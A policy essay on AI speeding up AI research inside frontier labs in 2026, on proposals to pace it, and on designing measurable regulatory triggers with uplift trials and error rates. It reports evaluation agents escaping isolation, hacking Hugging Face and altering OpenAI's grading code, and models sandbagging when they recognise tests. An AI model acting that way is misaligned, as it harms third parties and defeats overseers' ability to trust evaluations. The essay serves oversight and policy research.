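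There are also good reasons to want automated research. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* argues that an automated researcher could also work on safety and make advanced AI cheaper for everyone. But OpenAI admits that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace, and that more capable systems may be harder to monitor.

### What the companies measured

Three leading developers published figures in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* came out in September. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported Google DeepMind's findings in October, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November.

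| Developer | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude led | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI | Of the tasks researchers gave to agents that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents finished unaided | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Google DeepMind | How fast its models' scores rose on an internal index of capabilities | A steady rate, with no significant speed-up |

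Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. No task reached the top level, full autonomy. At the next level down, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, so the jump from 1 to 26 percent may partly reflect many tasks moving from collaborating to leading at about the same time.

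OpenAI also used AI as the judge. According to its September post, a classifier rated tasks whose outcome it could determine and estimated how long each would have taken a person. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

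These figures cannot be used to rank the companies, because each company measured something different. OpenAI counted only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so its success rate depends partly on how hard those tasks are. Anthropic's sample was meant to cover research and development generally, but its figure measures who leads the work, not how often the work succeeds. Google DeepMind measured the models that the research produced. A company could match Anthropic's level of automation and OpenAI's success rate without progressing any faster, if it was limited by computing power or human judgement.

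Google DeepMind also found that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He seems to have used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors. The two statements leave quite different impressions, although AI could be helping in this way while overall progress stays on trend.

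The developers produced all three sets of figures themselves. Any bias could be in either direction, because a high figure may impress investors and a low one may reassure regulators.

### Faster staff and faster progress

By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would with no AI.

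Even a true fourfold gain for staff would not make AI progress four times as fast. If half of a project's time goes to coding, and AI makes that half eight times faster, the whole project runs only 1.8 times faster. Waiting for experiments to finish can easily take up the other half.

Specialists disagree about how much gains in staff productivity speed up overall AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take productivity gains roughly ten times larger than it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is very sceptical of that estimate. It offers a guess that making staff about five times faster would be enough, and suggests that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times. Depending on which estimate is right, a survey showing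 a fivefold gain could mean that the pace had already doubled or that it was far from doubling.

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. From August to October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 employees.

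METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and a lower estimate of 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, so without AI the pace would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one.

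This is the best available evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65 percent on average. In November, Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that newer models still fell short of the standard it expects of employees.

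### Evidence the public cannot read

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. Admiral Inman had made much the same argument about cryptography.

METR's role resembles that of the National Research Council members who received classified briefings in the 1990s. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. That is much better than a company's unsupported assurance, but outsiders still have to trust METR's interpretation of data that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

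The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2, thought this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

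The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold. Reasonable people could disagree about this for months because the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 and the threshold was near 2.

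### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident is easier to recognise than a rate of progress. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

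OpenAI's own computers were affected too. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes a statement from the company that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This is closer to the feared harm than the attack on Hugging Face, because people rely on such evaluations to find out whether a model is safe.

The incident is stronger evidence than the laboratory accidents of 2014, which involved no enhanced viruses. In this case, isolation failed on a large scale for some of the most capable AI systems of the time. The incident is weaker evidence about everyday research, since agents being tested on hacking are more likely to hack than agents fixing a training run.

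OpenAI shut down the service it used for training on 20 July and restored it with more restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 percent, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2 percent. That increase offset about 85 percent of the reduction, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

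The restrictions were meant to make work on Astra more secure, and they may well have done so. But if the aim is to slow research, restricting one model will remove less of the risk, because the company will use its computers for another model instead.

Nobody had decided in advance what should follow a break-in like this. OpenAI's stated commitment is to respond "appropriately" to unacceptable risks, including by slowing or stopping, so the company decided what to pause and when to restart. A trigger set beforehand would have reduced that discretion. But it could also give a company a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents, and it would take effect only after something had gone wrong, when it was only luck that this incident was not worse.

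California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". A lawsuit can make companies more careful by making carelessness more expensive, but it is slow, and the state has to prove its case.

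### What an incident report sets off

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours. If both reporting periods had started when OpenAI shut down its training service on 20 July, New York's rule would have required a report by 23 July and California's by 4 August, when the two-week pause was nearly over.

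SB 53 may not have covered the break-in. As signed in 2025, it defines a critical safety incident in four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test that spread to a third party's computers falls within that exclusion.

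Neither law requires a pause, a test or any limit on the model after a company reports an incident. Officials can investigate, and a company that fails to report can face a fine. In California the reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the state must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Reporting alone may be enough when the evidence of danger is weak, but a company could report a serious incident on time and carry on as before.

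As with laboratory infections, incident reports would be more useful if they included a measure of how much work the agents had done. Reports should also come from people other than the developers. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and let them report incidents. Victims can report too, as Epoch AI did in November after agents in another company's safety evaluation tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website.

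### The proposals

On 28 July, eight days after OpenAI's shutdown, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political means of deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,100 signed at first, and 1,386 had signed by September, according to PyTorchKR's Korean post *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

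The letter is probably the easiest proposal to justify. It requires very little evidence of danger, because it calls for a way to slow AI research to be ready but leaves open when to use it. Anthropic had called for something similar in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the company's proposed system, in which companies in several countries could stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic, which had dropped its own commitment to pause, argued that one company stopping alone would only change who leads. It also conceded that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, so verification would take years of work and that work has to begin before anyone needs it.

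Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). His November proposal for common limits was more specific. As Kaplan describes it, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The limit would apply without anyone having to show that the next model was dangerous, and would lift once the company showed that it could supervise the model. This is a better exit condition than the administrative ones that ended the virology pauses.

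Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slowdown in a September essay on the grounds that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which he published in November, outlines a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause.

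These measures need different amounts of evidence. To block a training run, officials would need to find that it was risky, and the standard of evidence for that finding would matter as much as it does in the 2026 virology policy. The wait would apply to any much stronger model, even if nobody had found a danger in it, to give testers time to look for one.

A fixed wait would also have more effect as research got faster, whereas limits on key length and training compute became outdated as technology improved. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build a model with help from its latest one, and works half as fast without that help. A 90-day wait would cost it 45 days, making the cycle 25 percent longer. If AI help had already cut the cycle to 60 days, the same wait would make it 75 percent longer. The delay would be smaller if the company's older models were nearly as helpful as its latest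 one. A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, so that none was "much stronger" than the last.

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and any system with a listed "precursor" trait. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill requires evidence that a system has a listed trait, but not that it has caused harm or probably will.

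The virology policy bans mirror organisms on similar grounds, but hardly anybody is trying to make one, so that ban disrupts little research. A pause on advanced AI would be very expensive. If it cost $200 billion a year and halved the risk of a $10 trillion loss, it would be justified only if the probability of that loss were at least 1 in 25 a year. Supporters of the bill could fairly reply that they fear human extinction, a far greater loss. With a loss ten times as large, the threshold falls to 1 in 250.

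Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. This is a serious problem for a list of precursors, because a trait that seems like a distant warning sign when lawmakers draft a bill can be ordinary by the time they vote. In November Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. Sanders still wanted the full version in early December, when he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. The bill has not become law.

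### Regulatory capture and other objections

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because compliance would again be easier for Anthropic than for smaller rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's September call. Leading companies might well like rules that slow everybody down and preserve their current positions.

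Sacks's charge of self-interest fits the wait less well than other parts of the plan, because the wait would mostly burden the leading companies, whose models are much stronger, and give those behind them time to catch up. A proposal can also serve its author's interests and still be right. His objection is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the details, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous automated research is.

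Another objection is that the danger may never arrive. Anthropic itself describes a possible future in which progress levels off because AI never learns to choose good research problems, or because chips and electricity run short. In Anthropic's tests, Claude suggested a better next step than the human researcher 64 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that AI can match researchers' judgement in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

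A US law would also leave developers in other countries free to continue, and slowing research would delay its benefits, possibly including safety work. These are strong objections to a long national ban but much weaker objections to a 90-day wait, particularly if safety researchers are allowed to use the new model during the wait.

Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If he is right, proposals that depend on new laws or on years of work to verify an agreement could easily come too late, and the voluntary promises of a few companies would matter most at first. He acknowledges the estimates could be wrong. Measurements that outsiders could repeat every few months would show fairly soon whether they are.

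## How a trigger for frontier AI could be made measurable

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated restriction or safeguard. For some dangers of frontier AI, numbers could replace words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". But officials first have to decide how much evidence a restriction needs, and experts disagree about that.

### How much evidence to demand

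Hardly anyone argues for making AI policy without evidence. The last two US administrations had sharply different views on regulation, but according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), both issued directives that treat evidence as the foundation of policy. People disagree about what counts as evidence and what to do while it is missing.

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should govern frontier AI. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argued for obligations in proportion to the risk, partly because heavy burdens could curb innovation. They wanted officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of older technology such as search engines. They accepted simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past technologies as evidence,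 as well as harm that has already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

A nuclear weapon is an easy case because physicists understand it well. For biological attacks and loss of control, the evidence was partial, and experts who had read it gave estimates for serious harm that ranged from a few months to decades away.

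Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, had already criticised a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others, who wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. *Pitfalls* argues that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. *Pitfalls* also points out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, for instance, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

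The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that it is one in the case of AI. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas the evidence on the worst AI risks is much weaker. Casper and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that officials who insist on evidence before requiring any disclosure will find it harder to get that evidence.

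Their solution is to separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label is closer to a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. They take the cost a little too lightly, since an independent assessment involves more than paperwork. The simple decision rule still supports them, because a cheap measure is worthwhile even if the probability of harm is low. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting, so the two sides agree more than their slogans suggest.

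The remaining question is when to impose burdensome measures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed. In July a UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

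The dilemma alone doesn't favour either side. How long it is reasonable to wait depends on how much warning the evidence would give and how long the response would take. Agreeing on a trigger beforehand makes the response quicker.

### What each kind of threshold can measure

Officials could attach a trigger to an estimate of risk, a model's capability, its training compute or an incident.

| Threshold | Example | When anyone knows the answer | What it misses |
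|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe per year | Whenever someone makes an estimate | Little in principle, but the estimate may be badly wrong |
| Capability | Novices succeed 10 percentage points more often with the model | After training, before release | How many people would misuse it, and what else would stop them |
| Compute | 10²⁶ operations | Before training | More efficient training, and computing used after training |
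| Incident | A model breaks out of a test environment | After it happens | Harm without precedent, and incidents that nobody notices or reports |

A risk threshold is the most direct, since it concerns the probability and severity of the harm itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, argues that estimates of risk are not yet reliable enough and that capability thresholds are an effective compromise. AI companies have an interest in that conclusion because they already use capability thresholds, but it is also a fair description of the data.

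Capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as who is making threats, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Better tests would not fix this. If companies that sell synthetic DNA stopped screening their orders, for example, the same model would become more dangerous without any change in its score.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging a threshold by when people can determine the answer, how easily they can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. Compute can be determined early and is easy to measure. Incidents are known only after the harm, when the developer can no longer change how it trained the model. Incident counts can also mislead, since some companies report more carefully than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that many people don't report bad reactions to vaccines, even where the law requires it. They recommend starting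 with a narrow list of reportable events, making reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and widening the list later.

It makes sense to use all four. Compute can determine which models need testing, and test results can determine which safeguards apply. An incident can justify testing again. An estimate of risk, however rough, can help set the capability threshold.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing limits for misuse on expected harm. Suppose two groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and a group that completes a certain laboratory stage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A model that raises success at that stage by 10 percentage points adds 2 × 0.1 × 0.0001, or 1 in 50,000, to the yearly probability of catastrophe. This equals the threshold in the earlier example of ten flu laboratories. If 20 groups a year made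 the attempt, the limit would have to be 1 percentage point instead of 10.

Nobody knows these inputs well. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a key missing piece is experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of a biological attack. But a sceptic can at least see which assumption to dispute, which is impossible when the limit is defined as "meaningful" help.

### A complete trigger

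Replacing "meaningful uplift" with a number would make enforcement more consistent, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggests. But the trigger would also need to specify who does the measuring and what happens when the result is unclear, or people will argue about those points instead.

| Part of the trigger | Example for biological uplift |
|---|---|
| Observable | The share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory task in two weeks, with the model and without it |
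| Number | A difference of 10 percentage points |
| Tolerated error rates | At most a 5 percent chance of clearing a model that is at the limit, and at most a 10 percent chance of failing to clear one that gives no help |
| Measurer | A laboratory that the regulator chooses |
| Default when results are unclear | The safeguards apply |
| Response | Filters on dangerous questions, vetting of exempt users and protection against theft |
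| Expiry date | 12 months, unless the regulator renews the trigger and publishes its reasons |
| Exit condition | A new trial that clears the model |

The default for unclear results matters because many trials will produce them. Here it puts the burden of proof on the developer, giving them a reason to pay for a precise trial. This is reasonable when the response is filters and vetting, which are fairly cheap, but it would be much harder to justify if the response were to stop developing AI.

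The response needs a measurable standard too, because a company that promises only "filters" could install bad ones. In their review of company frameworks, Stelling and colleagues look for pairs of indicators, one measuring the danger and the other measuring how well the safeguards work. When the first reaches its limit, the second must reach a matching level.

The exit condition frees a particular model from restriction, while the expiry date removes an outdated threshold, such as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys, that officials would otherwise tend to keep. A useful trigger might lapse because officials are busy, so a short automatic extension would be sensible.

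### An uplift trial on a harmless task

Researchers could measure the observable in the table with a randomised trial. They might ask novices to put a gene for a fluorescent protein into a harmless strain of *E. coli*, a common teaching exercise. As in Hong and colleagues' trial, all the novices would have internet access, a random half would also have access to AI with its safety filters off, and the assessors would not know who had AI access.

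*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that *uplift* can refer to good or bad effects and to several kinds of study. Here it means the percentage of participants who succeed with the model minus the percentage who succeed without it.

Suppose that 5 percent of novices succeed without AI and that the regulator would be concerned if 15 percent succeeded with it. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

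**n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² ÷ (b − a)²**

where a is 0.05, b is 0.15 and p is their average, 0.10. The answer is about 140 per group, or 280 people altogether. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference when there is none to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if the true one is 10 points.

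Behavioural science studies normally aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80 percent power, but here that would mean missing one dangerous model in five. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least 95 percent power for this kind of trial, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That would take about 230 people per group. Real trials have been much smaller. The studies compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had between 8 and 153 participants.

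With 40 people per group, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

**1.96 × √((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 40) = 0.13**

or 13 points. If two people succeeded without AI and six with it, the measured difference would be 10 points, but the true one could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 23. A company could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift" from a result that is compatible with more than twice the limit.

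A better rule looks at the whole 95 percent confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval lies entirely below 10 points, the regulator clears the model. If it lies entirely above, the model has exceeded the limit. If it crosses 10 points, the result is unclear and the default applies. With 140 people per group, and seven successes in the group without AI, the rule would work like this:

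| Successes with AI | Difference | 95 percent interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 140 | 1 point | −4 to 7 points | Below the limit: cleared |
| 21 of 140 | 10 points | 3 to 17 points | Across the limit: safeguards apply by default |
| 42 of 140 | 25 points | 17 to 33 points | Above the limit: safeguards apply |

In the middle row, the trial shows that the model helps, but not whether it helps too much. A conventional significance test would have shown only that the model helps.

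This trial would meet the error rates in the complete trigger. It would clear a model that gives no help about 95 percent of the time, and would wrongly clear a model exactly at the limit about 3 percent of the time. With only 40 people per group, a useless model would be cleared at most about 60 percent of the time, so a developer confident in its model would want the larger trial. (These intervals use a simple formula that is rough when few people succeed. A real protocol should name a more exact one in advance.)

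Regulators can use trials to enforce only fairly coarse limits. If the limit were 1 point, as in the example with 20 groups of attackers, a trial with 80 percent power would need about 8,200 people per group. Regulators would then have to rely on indirect evidence or accept that nearly every result would be unclear.

The test participants are also a proxy for real attackers. Romero-Severson and colleagues think it is probably impossible to recruit a representative group, since nobody can enrol actual terrorists. Students paid by the hour may give up on a task that a determined group would repeat for months. A large bonus for success would help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that incentives can dramatically affect how people perform.

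### Rare failures and the example of aviation

Some safeguards have to work nearly every time. Suppose the regulator requires that a filter let through no more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If testers see no failures in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same rule to dispute Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory.

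People often take too much comfort from a short run of successes. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest at least 100 people as a starting point for a study meant to detect a success that happens 1 percent of the time. A group of 100 would miss one 37 percent of the time. A study would need about 300 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

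A test that requires a perfect score can reject a good filter. A filter that fails once in 10,000 requests, a tenth of the 0.1 percent limit, would still have a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. The regulator could instead allow one failure in about 4,700 trials, which supports the same limit. The good filter would then fail the test only about 8 percent of the time.

Getting independent trials is a bigger problem. If testers write 100 dangerous questions and reword each one 30 times, they have 3,000 requests but perhaps only 100 independent trials, and the limit they can support rises from 0.1 percent to 3 percent. The 0.1 percent figure also applies only to requests like the ones in the test, while attackers search for whatever works. Bengio and colleagues report that people have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Testers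 therefore also need skilled people trying to break the filter.

Aviation has a mature numerical limit. The usual standard for large airliners is that any failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving this through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour, and the aircraft crashes only if all three fail in the same hour, the probability of a crash is 1 in a billion per hour.

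AI developers can't do this yet, partly because they lack aviation's accident data. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists also cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. AI safeguards may fail together, as Anthropic's filters and logging did, so multiplying their failure rates would repeat Fouchier's mistake. Unlike the failure of a metal aircraft part, an attack on an AI system would also be aimed at its weakest point.

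A limit of one catastrophe in a set number of years of AI use would look rigorous but would not be. Developers could still follow aviation in setting numerical standards for individual parts and checking which parts depend on each other.

### When the measurement goes wrong

Trials with novices are often slower than model releases. A permanent test laboratory with an approved protocol and a pool of volunteers would shorten the delay. Regulators could also stage the release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners, at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed before the public launch on 9 July. Late results are still useful, because if a trial clears a strong model, the regulator can usually clear weaker ones without a new trial. However, a result for an old model cannot clear a new,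 stronger one.

A badly run trial will make a model look safer than it is. Novices may ask poor questions, or the testers may give the model too little computing time or leave out useful software. Testers should give the group with AI some training in using it, and should repeat the computer-based parts with more and more computing time. If the score is still rising when they stop, they have found only a lower limit on what the model can do, and should not use the result to clear the model.

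Measured uplift will also be too low if people in the group without AI secretly use it at home, a problem *STREAM (ChemBio)* raises. In the worked example, if a quarter of that group used an equally good model, the group's success rate would rise from 5 to 7.5 percent and the measured difference would fall from 10 points to 7.5. Supervised sessions and anonymous questionnaires afterwards would help, but secret use will get harder to prevent as daily use of AI becomes more common.

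Models that recognise tests are a more worrying problem, because more participants and bigger budgets won't fix it. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and in experiments some have performed worse when tested. Tests built from records of ordinary use would be harder to recognise. Uplift trials are already partly protected, because novices asking about a routine laboratory procedure look much like ordinary users. Testers could also briefly train a copy of the model on the task. A jump in its score would suggest that the model had been scoring below its ability. None of these checks is conclusive, so a low score should count as unclear if the model shows signs of recognising the test.

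Developers also assess much of their own work. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. Seven of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' review scored zero on involving internal auditors. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that rules may achieve little when companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. Companies may also have a legal reason not to examine risks too closely. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses that an engineer's e-mail about a possible danger could later help an opponent in court.

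The obvious remedy is for the regulator to choose the testers and pay them from a fee on all large developers. But outside testers still need the company's help to run an unreleased model, and few people have the skills to test one. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* warns that regulated companies can also gain influence through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. A fixed protocol limits this influence somewhat, because everyone knows beforehand which result counts.

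The rule also limits retries. A model exactly at the limit has about a 3 percent chance of passing one trial by luck. A company that ran five trials without telling the regulator and submitted the best would have a 14 percent chance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends registering each trial with a national AI safety institute before it starts, on a secure system because the methods could be dangerous. The regulator could then count every trial. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models this kind of problem mathematically, with the rule as a cut-off on measured evidence and the company choosing whether to enter the market. In practice, a retry should cost enough that a company with a dangerous model gains nothing by hoping for a lucky pass.

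Publishing the number may tempt developers to train for the test. A developer could teach its model to be unhelpful with fluorescent bacteria and leave its other biological skills unchanged. Secrecy would prevent that, but outsiders could not then tell whether the regulator was applying its own rule. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House chose secrecy in August for its new framework for evaluating frontier AI. There may be good security reasons to hide parts of the framework, but knowing the limit, the error rates and the response would not help an attacker. A regulator could therefore publish those and keep only the tasks secret. It would need to change the tasks every year or so and run a few old ones alongside the new, to check that the test had not become easier.
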